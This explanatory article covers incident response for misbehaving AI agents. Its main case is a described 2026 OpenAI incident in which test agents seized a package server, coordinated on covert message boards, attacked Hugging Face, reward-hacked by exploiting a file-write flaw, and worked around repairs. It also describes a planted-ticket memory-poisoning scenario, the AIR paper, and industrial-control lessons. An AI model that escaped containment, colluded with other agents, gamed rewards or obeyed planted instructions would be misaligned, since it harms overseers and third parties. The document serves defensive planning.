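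A company that uses a hosted model sends its evidence to a third party, even when it has approved access. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 in-house, which kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, on its own systems. Sending the logs to an OpenAI model in July would also have given them to the company whose agents had carried out the attack, though nobody at Hugging Face could have known this at the time.

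The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to arrange access to an open model in advance and test whether it can analyse malicious code. This is good advice for a company with the hardware to run one, but the retailer would probably do better to pay a forensic firm that already has such a model set up.

### Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act

Repairs can destroy evidence as well. If the retailer rewrites its agent's instructions, it may stop the bad behaviour but lose the chance to find out what caused it. For some systems, Article 73(6) of the European Union's AI Act requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

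The rule covers high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as those used for hiring or for ranking emergency patients. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The rule almost certainly wouldn't cover the retailer's support agent. It probably wouldn't cover the July incident either, because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never released, and the Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it doesn't similarly restrict them from altering the models.

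Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it will have little effect until the rules defining high-risk systems also apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Suppose a hospital's agent starts ranking urgent patients too low, and its provider thinks adding one line to the prompt will fix the problem. Patients are at risk until someone acts. Article 73(6) requires corrective action and, read narrowly, restricts only investigations, so the provider could add the line immediately. But engineers often investigate by changing something and seeing whether the problem goes away, so a regulator could reasonably treat an experimental fix as part of the investigation.

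The provider can avoid most of this difficulty by taking the agent out of service while staff rank patients by hand. An agent with a memory changes every time it handles another case, but switching it off need not alter it. The provider can then save a complete copy, tell the authority what it intends to change and make the repair. The article requires the provider to inform the authority but does not require it to wait for permission.

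Timing is less clear. The paragraph describes what a provider must do after reporting an incident. Reports are generally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that altered its system on the first day and reported on the fourteenth might argue that it had followed the wording. But without a copy of the original system, neither the provider nor the authority could be sure what had gone wrong.

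## Removing the cause and returning to service

After a team has contained an incident and saved the evidence, it has to remove the cause and return the affected systems to service. Suppose an intruder enters a web server through a software flaw and creates a hidden account. The team patches the flaw, wipes the server, reinstalls it from a clean copy and restores the data from a backup made before the break-in. It then watches the server closely in case the intruder returns.

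Reinstalling the server is safer than just deleting the hidden account, because the team may not have found everything the intruder left. Reinstalling works because the intruder is outside the server and the server's software does not adapt in response to the attack. But if an AI agent caused the incident, returning the system to service can restart the intruder.

### Causes that survive a rebuild

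| Cause | What rebuilding the server does | What else the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the server's software | Removes it, if the team patches the right flaw | Look for similar flaws |
| Harmful text in the agent's memory or data | Nothing, or restores it from a backup | Delete the text and anything the agent derived from it |
| Files that agents leave for each other | Clears them from that server | Stop agents leaving new ones |
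| Behaviour the model learned in training | Nothing | Retrain or replace the model |
| A task that nobody can complete as set | Nothing | Fix the task, or let the agent report it |

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, advises responders to find and reset every place where an agent system stores state, because replacing the model alone leaves the others untouched. These places include the model, the agent's memory, the documents it searches, its startup instructions, its plug-ins and any hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). Matsuoka warns that further training on clean examples may not remove a hidden behaviour that a model has learned.

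Backups make it harder to remove the cause. Suppose a planted ticket reaches the retailer's support agent on 3 March, and the agent saves a note to its memory that refunds for a certain supplier need no checks. On 10 March it starts issuing those refunds. A backup from 9 March contains both the ticket and the note, while one from 2 March is clean but lacks a week of orders.

The retailer should restore the newer backup and then delete the ticket, the note and any later notes based on it. It can do this only if the memory records where each note came from. Otherwise the safest choice is to empty the memory. A support agent loses little this way because the orders are in the database. If several copies of the agent share a memory, the team has to stop them all first, or one may write the deleted note back.

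### The rebuild of 5–8 July

OpenAI's responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July after finding an unauthorised administrator account on the package server and plug-ins that let agents run commands there. They took the server offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a replacement. The replacement blocked the flaw that agents had used to become administrators, and it limited the requests they could make. OpenAI brought the new server online at 01:16 on 6 July. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory.

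As a server repair, this was quick and fairly thorough. The fresh installation removed the hidden accounts and plug-ins as well as the old message board.

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents used the new server to reach a public bug tracker on the internet, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the server came online. OpenAI had paused a number of tests for part of that time and resumed them on 7 July. The earliest run in METR's collection of transcripts began at about 21:00 that day, so the server may have contained the returning agents for only about three hours.

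By late afternoon on 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages again. Agents later organised the attack on Hugging Face on a separate board. According to METR, an agent that didn't know about the earlier board started this one at about 23:00. About seven hours before, the agent had found that it could create folders on the server. It had since noticed that other agents were using the same server, and it worked out that it could ask them for help in a folder name. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

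This is good evidence that the old messages were not the only cause. OpenAI had erased them, and the agent that started the main board had not read the new ones either.

### Models trained while the first board existed

The model behind most of the July attack began training on 11 June, according to Willison's timeline. By then the first message board was a month old, and the model's agents could use what earlier agents had written there.

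Reinforcement learning, the kind of training involved, scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If a model gets a high score by cheating, training reinforces the cheating too.

In one case OpenAI found, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It discovered a flaw that let it write files to where the original was stored, used the flaw to access the original, and copied it into its answer. The answer earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks.

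OpenAI also searched the reasoning from one of the model's training runs for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Replacing the package server on 6 July could not undo any of this, because training had changed the model itself.

It is less certain how much the first board contributed. The agents that started it in May had no earlier board to learn from, so a model can invent one without having seen one. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a side effect of training agents to work together through an official collaboration tool. In the July tests, tens of thousands of agents were also given very hard tasks, which could help explain why a new board appeared so quickly.

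OpenAI's review compared different stages of one training run. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with access to a message board and one without, and give both the same tasks.

### The case against restarting

In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi considers OpenAI's decision to continue training after the rebuild a worse failure than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had patched the flaw but kept training models that had already learned with the board available. In thezvi's view, it should have stopped all training and rolled every affected model back to a version from before the incident began.

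OpenAI later disclosed that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board. This weakens part of thezvi's criticism, because those leaders could not have weighed the board's effect on training.

But they had found a server under the agents' control, and that was enough reason to ask why the agents had taken it over. The measures OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July all concern the server and access to it, and none was a check on whether the models would try again. That would be reasonable after an ordinary break-in, where restoring the server doesn't bring back the intruder, but here restarting the tests brought back the same kind of agent with the same impossible tasks.

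To return the models to earlier versions, OpenAI would have had to discard the main model's whole training run, about three and a half weeks of work by 5 July, because the run began after the first board appeared. This would not have fully solved the problem, since agents had invented the board without that training.

thezvi also suggests changing the tasks. A developer could try each training task on an existing model first and inspect any that the model never solves. It could also reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI has since begun expanding graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This seems as important as repairing the server, because an agent that can earn a reward by stopping has less reason to look for a way out.

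### The shutdown of 19–29 July

OpenAI's response two weeks later went much further.

| | 5–7 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Rebuilt and back in use within hours | Blocked, then removed from the research environment |
| Other machines | No rebuild reported | Known compromised machines reinstalled; full rebuild of the cluster begun |
| ExploitGym test | Resumed on 7 July | Blocked from running |
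| Models | Returned to testing | Main family shut down |
| Return to service | Hacking tests resumed together | Decided for each workload |

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six sets of programs that agents had created on the cluster and disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then started rebuilding the cluster's machines, database and storage. Repairing only the visible damage would have been risky because agents had gained administrator access to the whole cluster.

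Staff had reported that the main model's family was shut down by 23 July. Two days later, OpenAI also stopped training and using any models derived from the main one. It moved the family's saved versions into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began encrypting them with new keys.

The version OpenAI found still running on 29 July was a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from some stage of its training. It had kept running for six days after staff reported the shutdown complete, though OpenAI does not report that it did any harm. A team therefore needs a list of every copy before it can say a model is gone.

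That list should include fine-tuned versions and any models trained on the original's outputs, since these may have picked up the same behaviour. Developers should also keep transcripts of the misbehaviour out of future training data, unless they are using them to teach a model what to avoid.

Shutting down one model family did not remove every model that could behave this way. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack, and the agents that retook the package server on 19 July ran on another model. OpenAI points out that the GPT-5.6 models it offers to customers run with safeguards that the test versions lacked. That is a good reason not to withdraw the product, but it means the safeguards are part of the remedy, and removing them for another test brings back some of the original risk.

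OpenAI didn't restart everything at once. It approves each workload separately, based on its environment, network access, prompt, monitoring and review. Even the less risky hacking tests did not get automatic permission to resume. OpenAI says training and tests involving tool use now need a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. Smaller runs would also have been useful before 7 July, when the hacking tests restarted with tens of thousands of agents.

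### AIR: incident response inside the agent

OpenAI's staff took 11 days to notice that agents were back on the internet. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tried to shorten such delays by building incident response into an agent's own loop.

A developer writes rules, mostly in ordinary English. Each rule names a tool, a condition that counts as an incident and the repair to make. After the agent uses a tool, the software selects the rules for that tool and has the agent check whether any of their conditions hold. If one does, the agent carries out the repair and ends its task. The agent then writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. The software checks the agent's later plans against that rule and blocks any action that matches.

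For example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's settings might copy a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR has the agent delete the copy and look for other copies. The new rule then blocks plans to copy system files into ordinary users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent running on GPT-5. The first four rows below give totals across all incident types, and the last row is from a separate experiment in which agents attempted the same tasks three times.

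| | Coding agent | Simulated household robot | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 | 143 | 44 |
| Repaired | 122 of 122 repairable | 134 | 43 |
| Repeat prevented by a new rule | 535 | 138 | 43 |
| Incidents in each of three rounds | 54, 6, 0 | 67, 5, 2 | 8, 1, 0 |

When the researchers removed the repair instructions and let the agent work out its own repair, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. On average, AIR took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and 11 to 26 seconds to repair it. It raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks for the robot and browser agent, but it made such tasks take about 40% longer.

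The coding results also show how often repair is impossible. The researchers classed 18 of the 25 types of coding incident as irreversible, including posting a private file online. Those 18 types accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents, so in most cases AIR could only try to prevent a repeat.

The fall in incidents over three rounds is impressive, but because the agents repeated the same tasks, it mainly shows that the rules stopped known problems. The coding agent ended up with only nine rules after 54 incidents in the first round, so each rule probably covered several similar cases. The fall is much weaker evidence that the rules would stop unfamiliar incidents.

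AIR would suit the retailer's everyday mistakes, such as a refund for the wrong order. It is a weaker defence against agents like those in July, because the agent itself decides whether an incident has happened and carries out the repair. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning and suggest sending doubtful cases to a person or a separate check. Their experiments used risky tasks but did not test an agent trying to get round the rules.

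Adding a rule also leaves the model unchanged. In early July OpenAI blocked one way of taking over the package server, and agents later found another. AIR at least ends the task after an incident, so the same run can't keep searching for a workaround.

Automatic repair can also destroy evidence. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent opens a fraudulent email and then deletes it, although investigators would want to read it. The software should first save a copy out of the agent's reach.

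### Tests before a model returns

Before returning a server to service, a team can repeat the original attack and check that it fails. The model needs a similar test, but the team should look for attempts as well as successes, because an agent's failed attempt to break into a repaired server shows only that the server has improved.

The team should first find out whether the cause is in the model or in its stored memory. It can run the suspect model with an empty memory, then run a different model with the suspect memory. If only the suspect model misbehaves, clearing the memory will not be enough. If both models misbehave, the model and the memory may both need fixing, or the task itself may be the cause.

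The test should also recreate the conditions that led to the incident. For the July models, that means impossible tasks, long reasoning allowances and several agents running at once. The team could plant a fake password or a message that seems to come from another agent, and see whether the agents use the password or act on the message. The test should run in a closed environment that can't reach any real outside system. A good result would be for the agent to report that the task is impossible and stop.

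After the incident, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the software and instructions from OpenAI's public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold, but the July tests had used simpler instructions. A model that looks safe in one setting can therefore behave badly in another, so the team should test it with the weakest safeguards it will have after it returns to service.

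Even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that try to break out may be too small for a large test. Suppose one agent in ten would normally try, and better instructions reduce this to one in a thousand. In a test with 30,000 agents, about 30 would still try, and in July one agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

Rarer behaviour takes more runs to find, as with reruns during an investigation. If an agent misbehaves with a small probability *p* in each run, a team needs about 3/*p* independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 runs with no cases, which might be roughly as many as it plans to launch.

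Agents that can communicate are not independent either, because one can persuade others to join in. Testing them separately would miss this, so the team also needs to test whole groups.

A model may also recognise the test. The July agents spent much effort working out how their task would be scored, and another model might reason about what it must do to return to service. The team should look for this in the model's reasoning if it is readable. Developers who retrain a failed model should keep some test tasks out of the training, because the model may learn to pass only the tasks it has seen.

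No practical test can rule out rare behaviour, so the model should return to service gradually, starting with a few closely monitored runs. The team should decide in advance what would make it halt the runs, such as any message between agents that are supposed to be isolated. The team can then add more agents or longer tasks one change at a time, so that if the behaviour recurs, staff know which change came before it.

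The retailer can't retrain a model it rents, but it can do a smaller version of this. It could run the agent on copies of old tickets, including the planted one and several reworded versions of it, with a fake database and no power to issue real refunds. If the agent follows the planted instructions again, the retailer can try a different model or stop the agent from issuing refunds. The retailer should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

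## What industrial control systems teach about isolation and shutdown

An industrial control system runs a physical process, such as refining oil or treating water. Sensors measure temperature, pressure or flow, and small computers called controllers compare the readings with target values and adjust valves and pumps. Operators follow the process on screens in a control room. These systems are one kind of operational technology (OT), which covers any computer equipment that senses or changes the physical world, including heating controls and electronic door locks.

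Disconnecting or switching off industrial control equipment can be dangerous. Suppose a controller runs the pump that cools a chemical reactor. If responders disconnect the controller from the control room, the pump may keep running, but operators can no longer see the temperature or change the flow. If responders switch the controller off, the pump may stop while the chemicals keep producing heat.

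NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable". Rebooting a component, which is routine for office computers, is usually unacceptable too, and operators often must plan outages days or weeks ahead. The guide also tells operators to consider what automatic blocking tools might disrupt before installing them. A tool that isolates a healthy machine once in every hundred actions is accurate enough for office computers, but probably not for the controller of a cooling pump.

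### Zones, safe states and safety systems

Operators therefore decide in advance where they can disconnect. They group machines with similar functions and security needs into zones, and use firewalls to control traffic between the zones. The widely used Purdue model arranges equipment in levels, with sensors and motors at Level 0, controllers at Level 1, control-room systems at Level 2, site-wide systems at Level 3, and office networks at Levels 4 and 5. Stouffer and colleagues recommend allowing connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer can't send commands straight to a controller.

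ISA/IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, divides a system into zones joined by controlled connections called conduits. Each conduit gives operators a predefined place to disconnect one zone from another. The standards also describe an "island mode", in which a control system blocks all traffic across its boundary. A plant that has prepared for this can keep running while responders clean up the office network. Where data needs to travel in only one direction, operators can install a data diode, a device that blocks traffic in the other.

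Equipment also needs a safe state to go to when something fails, which may be on or off. A gas burner is usually safe with its fuel valve closed, but a cooling pump may be safer running. Losing the network can send equipment into its safe state, so Stouffer and colleagues advise operators to define how much disruption each component can tolerate before that happens.

The retailer could do the same for its support agent. When the agent's software can't check for a stop command, it could keep running for 30 seconds and then halt, so a brief network fault wouldn't interrupt customer support.

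Hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system in addition to the ordinary control system. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading passes a set limit. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, so it should still work if the ordinary control system fails. Engineers traditionally kept the two systems separate. Some newer designs let them exchange data, which is convenient but may give an intruder a route from one to the other.

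### TRITON: a restart without an explanation

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia. They had entered the company's office network by May through a badly configured firewall, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which draws on public reports. From there they reached an engineering workstation that staff used to program the safety controllers, and they used it to install malware now known as TRITON.

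On 2 June the malware accidentally tripped one safety controller, which halted refinery operations. Specialists from Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, tested the controller at the plant and then in a laboratory. E&E News reports that they found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week, while the intruders were still in its network.

The intruders had two more months to test their tools. At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six safety controllers tripped and shut the refinery down again. Each controller has several processors that check one another's programs, and the check had failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes this to bugs in the malware. Without those bugs, the plant might have had no warning. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian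 Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the intruders designed TRITON to let the refinery run dangerously while appearing normal.

The second outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That looks far too low for a full shutdown, because the company sells more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $1 million an hour. E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the gap.

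In June the engineers had tested the controller that stopped, but the cause was on the computer used to program it. Finding nothing wrong with the controller was a reason to look further, because a healthy safety controller shouldn't stop a refinery without cause. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 signs of the intrusion before the August shutdown and judges that staff were more likely to have noticed 14 of them. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but operators did see one warning every day. Each controller has a physical key and accepts changes over the network only when the key is in the "program" position. According to Rhysider, who interviewed the responders for the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, staff had left the keys of all six controllers in that position, where turning one back meant a ten-minute walk, and routinely cleared the alarms about it.

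The August shutdown was nearly attributed to a mechanical problem, as the June one had been. Julian Gutmanis, one of the responders, told Rhysider that the plant first described it to him that way. His team arrived about two weeks later. WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World’s “Most Murderous” Malware* (2019) notes that the plant had already restarted by then because managers found the downtime too expensive. The team had to investigate in a running plant whose safety systems it did not trust. Naser Aldossary, another responder, remembers walking outside and wondering whether the air was safe to breathe.

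The intruders reacted to the investigation. They deleted their tools from the workstation, although the responders had already copied its contents. When the company changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders altered phone numbers in its contact lists to receive the codes. Later, according to the FBI, they got into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. The responders also worried that cutting the intruders' connection might trigger something they had left behind in the plant.

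Both shutdowns brought the refinery to a safe state, as designed. The mistake in June was to restart without knowing why the refinery had stopped. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its tests on 7 July 2026.

The safety system was separate from ordinary control, but staff programmed it from a workstation that intruders could reach over the network. The FBI now recommends connecting such workstations only to the safety network, auditing the keys and displaying an alarm whenever a key is in the program position. Petro Rabigh's operators already had alarms, so a plant also needs someone responsible for turning the key out of that position.

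### Norsk Hydro: isolating a whole company

In the early hours of 19 March 2019, ransomware began encrypting computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The same day, Hydro announced that it had isolated all its plants and operations and was switching to manual procedures as far as possible. It isolated them to stop the infection from spreading between plants, according to Moody's in *LockerGoga cyberattack on Norsk Hydro*. The company reported no safety incidents.

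The effects varied a lot between Hydro's businesses. Norsk Hydro's *Hydro subject to cyber-attack* (2019) reported that energy and alumina production ran normally that day, as did the Norwegian smelters, though with more manual work. Keeping the smelters running mattered because molten aluminium can solidify in the equipment during a long stoppage. The business that presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames did much worse, and several of its European plants stopped temporarily. Argus' *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019) reported that two days later it was still running at about half capacity and supplying customers from stock.

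Staff and outside specialists then checked every PC and server in the company and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. Hydro estimates the total cost at around 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time. Argus' *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge* reports that first-quarter sales volumes in the worst-hit business fell 8% from a year earlier. The attack came 13 days before the quarter ended. Running at half capacity for that long would lose about 7% of a quarter's output, so the attack could account for most of the fall.

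These figures don't separate the cost of isolation from the cost of the ransomware. A plant with encrypted servers would have struggled even if its network had stayed connected. The case is better evidence that a large industrial company can isolate its plants quickly without an accident, and that manual operation works much better in some parts of a business than in others.

### An independent way to stop an agent

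The retailer's stop command relies on the agent's own software and login, so it is far less independent than a refinery's safety system. An independent stop command would copy each part of that system.

| Part | At a refinery | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A separate pressure gauge | The database's own log of refunds |
| Logic | A fixed limit, checked by a separate controller | A fixed limit on refunds per hour, checked on a separate machine |
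| Action | Closing a fuel valve | Freezing the agent's virtual machine and blocking its access to the database |
| Protection against changes | A physical key | Approval from two members of staff, through accounts the agent can't reach |

The logic should be a simple program, because an AI model could be vulnerable to the same planted instructions as the agent. But a simple program can check only for what its programmers thought of. Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a vessel becomes dangerous, but no single number shows that an agent is doing harm. An agent could send customers' addresses to a stranger while staying well within the refund limit, so the retailer would still need its monitor for such cases.

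Automatic stops also have to be rare enough for staff to take them seriously. Triconex safety devices stop a process without waiting for human approval if enough of them detect a problem, according to E&E News. Suppose that three independent sensors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, and that the system stops the process only when at least two raise an alarm. The chance of a false stop that day is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If each sensor misses a real danger 10% of the time, the system misses it about 2.8% of the time, so requiring two alarms reduces both false stops and missed dangers compared with relying on one sensor.

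The calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. Three copies of the same AI monitor would probably miss the same things, so the retailer would gain little by letting them vote. It would do better to combine different signals, such as an unusual number of refunds, a request to an unfamiliar server and an alert from the monitor.

### Planned cuts and work by hand

Isolation points planned in advance also suit agents. The retailer could put the monitor and the stop service in a separate zone from the agent and the package server. A one-way link could carry the agent's log to the monitor. Even if the agent took over its host, it could not use that link to read anything in the monitor's zone, such as the alert rules. The agent could still put harmful text in the log, including instructions aimed at the monitor, so the retailer would have to test whether the monitor ignores them.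 The stop command goes the other way, so it needs a separate connection. That connection should lead to the software that runs the virtual machine, which can freeze the agent without its cooperation.

An intruder can still get through zones by crossing them one at a time. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders went from the company's remote-access service to a buffer network and then to the engineering workstation. OpenAI's agents similarly got out through a server they had permission to use. The boundary still helped Petro Rabigh's investigators, who traced the intruders' route using its firewall's records of successful and failed connections. The retailer should also log traffic between its zones, including traffic that its rules allow.

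The retailer also needs to plan and practise working without the agent. Suppose the agent answers 2,000 tickets a day and the remaining staff can answer 400. The backlog would grow by 1,600 tickets a day and reach 8,000 after a five-day outage. The retailer could reduce the damage by deciding beforehand which tickets come first, such as those about dangerous products, and by keeping instructions for handling tickets manually somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent. Switching the agent off for a morning every few months would show whether staff still know how to issue a refund. It would also make managers less reluctant to stop the agent in a real incident.

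### Stopping halfway through a task

A safe state is harder to define for an agent than for a burner. Suppose a hospital's agent is moving prescriptions from an old computer system to a new one, cancelling each prescription in the old system before entering it in the new one. If responders stop the agent between those two steps, the patient has no prescription in either system, and a nurse may miss a dose of insulin. Letting the agent enter the prescription before stopping it would take a few more seconds and leave the patient better off.

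Databases deal with a smaller version of this problem by grouping changes into a transaction and undoing them all if one fails. But an ordinary transaction doesn't cover two systems that were never built to work together, and nothing can undo an email someone has already read. The hospital could enter the new prescription before cancelling the old one, but if the agent stopped in between, the patient might get two doses.

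A better approach is to define points at which the agent can stop safely, such as after each patient. An ordinary stop command would then mean "finish work on this patient, then halt". Software outside the agent should enforce a time limit, because a misbehaving agent might never finish with its current patient. If the limit passes, the software freezes the agent and tells staff which patient to check. If 50 copies of the agent are running, an immediate stop could leave staff with up to 50 patients to check, so the list of those patients has to exist before anyone orders the stop.

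A person can finish a task that an agent started. If someone has hijacked the hospital's agent, it may enter the wrong dose, so a pharmacist should finish the open cases from the old system's records. The July 2026 agents are a much easier case, because no patient or customer was waiting for their test results and OpenAI could have frozen them immediately.

A controller that loses its connection does what an engineer programmed it to do, but an agent may look for another way to connect. Industrial responders have experience with human intruders who adapt, as at Petro Rabigh, but those intruders were separate from the refinery they attacked. With an agent, the system that responders want to bring to a safe state may itself be working against them.

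For this reason, a fixed rule in the software around the model should determine what happens when a connection fails, rather than the model itself. Staff should also keep response plans and drill reports where the agent can't read them. The intruders at Petro Rabigh had to break into a file server to read about the response, but a company's agent may already have permission to search the folder that holds these documents.

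### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* applies some of the same ideas to plants that use AI. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

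CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, so CISA suggests using safety limits or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent information.

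The fallback is ordinary automation or manual control. CISA tells operators to set thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI's performance drops too low, and to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features in the equipment they buy. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. They can keep those skills by practising checking the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. Managers will probably find this advice the easiest to postpone, because practice takes time now and helps only in an emergency.

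CISA prefers designs that send data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. These designs would make the AI much simpler to isolate. Responders could disconnect an AI system that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, and the generator would keep running. An AI system that adjusts the generator's controls would be harder to disconnect.

CISA wants operators to update their existing safety and incident response plans to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and to explain how to bypass or replace it. The plans should address malicious activity against an AI system as well as failure of the system. Misaligned behaviour fits best under failure, but most plans for equipment failure assume that the broken part has stopped working. A plan for a failed agent should assume that the agent is still running and still has access to whatever it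 was using. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary machine, which would avoid the confusion that shared accounts caused at OpenAI.

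## The order of steps and who decides

Some response steps make later ones impossible. If the retailer's team isolates the support agent's machine and then sends a stop command, the command never arrives. The team also loses time if nobody knows who is allowed to stop the agent. Both problems are much easier to solve before an incident.

### NIST's criteria for containment

The 2012 guide from NIST lists six criteria for choosing how to contain an incident:

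- the damage or theft that the incident could cause;
- the need to preserve evidence;
- the availability of services, such as connections that customers use;
- the time and resources a measure takes;
- its effectiveness, since some measures contain an incident only partly;
- its duration, which might be four hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one.

AWS's *Containment*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, still refers to these criteria. NIST doesn't rank them. It advises organisations to decide in advance which risks they can accept and to write a separate strategy for each major type of incident.

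By these criteria, freezing the support agent's machine is better than deleting it, which destroys evidence, or isolating it, which may leave programs running. Tickets go unanswered while the machine is frozen, but that delay is acceptable.

For agents, a team should add a seventh criterion to NIST's six: whether a measure disables something the team will need next. Revoking the support agent's login looks excellent on the original six because it takes seconds and few resources, but the agent's software needs that login to check for a stop command.

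NIST warns against delaying containment to watch an intruder, and this warning applies even more strongly to an organisation's own agent. If the agent is attacking someone else, an organisation that keeps watching is also supplying the computer for the attack. Watching an agent is also less useful than watching an intruder, because investigators with a saved record can replay the agent's decisions later on an isolated machine.

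### Where published sequences disagree

The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to make forensic copies before containing an incident. For an agent, containment includes disabling its tools and revoking leaked keys. Responders rotate keys and tokens later, during eradication and recovery.

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents by Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun (2026), gives nearly the reverse order, in which responders revoke the agent's credentials, block its outbound traffic, freeze its task queues and then snapshot its sandboxes.

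Copying the agent's memory before revoking its access leaves the agent running while staff work, and the memory changes as they copy it. Revoking access first may cut off the stop command and alert the agent that someone has noticed it.

Neither document seems to be meant as a strict timetable. Another list in Dehghantanha's survey puts blocking egress before revoking credentials. The steps in one of the Coalition's sample playbooks, for an agent with planted instructions in its configuration, are to take the agent offline, alert security staff and then log the incident, with no step for copying anything first. But a tired responder may well follow a list from top to bottom, so whoever writes the list should put the steps in the order they want followed.

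Elsewhere, the survey describes a better way to handle an agent that behaves suspiciously. Operators can pause its ability to act, or let it only simulate actions, while keeping its session state. This greatly reduces the conflict between stopping the agent and preserving its state. The survey pairs the pause with revoking short-lived credentials, but at the retailer, revoking them is safe only if the pause comes first.

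*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also puts evidence first, but for a different reason. It advises teams to secure logs and record model versions before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. It also recommends pausing access to the model whenever possible. The worry about early explanations is reasonable, since OpenAI's responders treated the July server takeover as an ordinary compromised server and restarted the tests. But a team can avoid that mistake without leaving the agent running if it marks the cause as undetermined on the incident form.

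*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with far larger emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The response has two steps. Containment cuts the systems off from what they need to run, such as data centres, networks or power. Threat neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone relaxes containment, because otherwise the same danger returns. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a small example of the danger returning without the second step.

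NIST's examples of containment durations, such as four hours, suit a firewall rule that staff will replace with a patch. An agent should instead stay contained until the team has tested the cause and removed it, even if that takes longer than planned.

Gruetzemacher also recommends different methods for accidents and adversaries. For accidents, operators install circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall fast. Against an AI system that is deliberately undermining human control, officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they verify that it worked.

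The July agents have features of both groups. Gruetzemacher counts unplanned coordination among agents as an accident, but these agents also found new ways around OpenAI's repairs, as an adversary would, so a quick reset was the wrong response. A sensible compromise is to stop agents automatically, as in an accident, and restart them only after verification, as with an adversary. If the circuit breaker itself fails, Gruetzemacher wants disconnection to be the default.

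In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers establish escalation protocols, hold regular exercises and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. In their main recommendations, they don't specify whether to revoke access, stop the agent or preserve evidence first.

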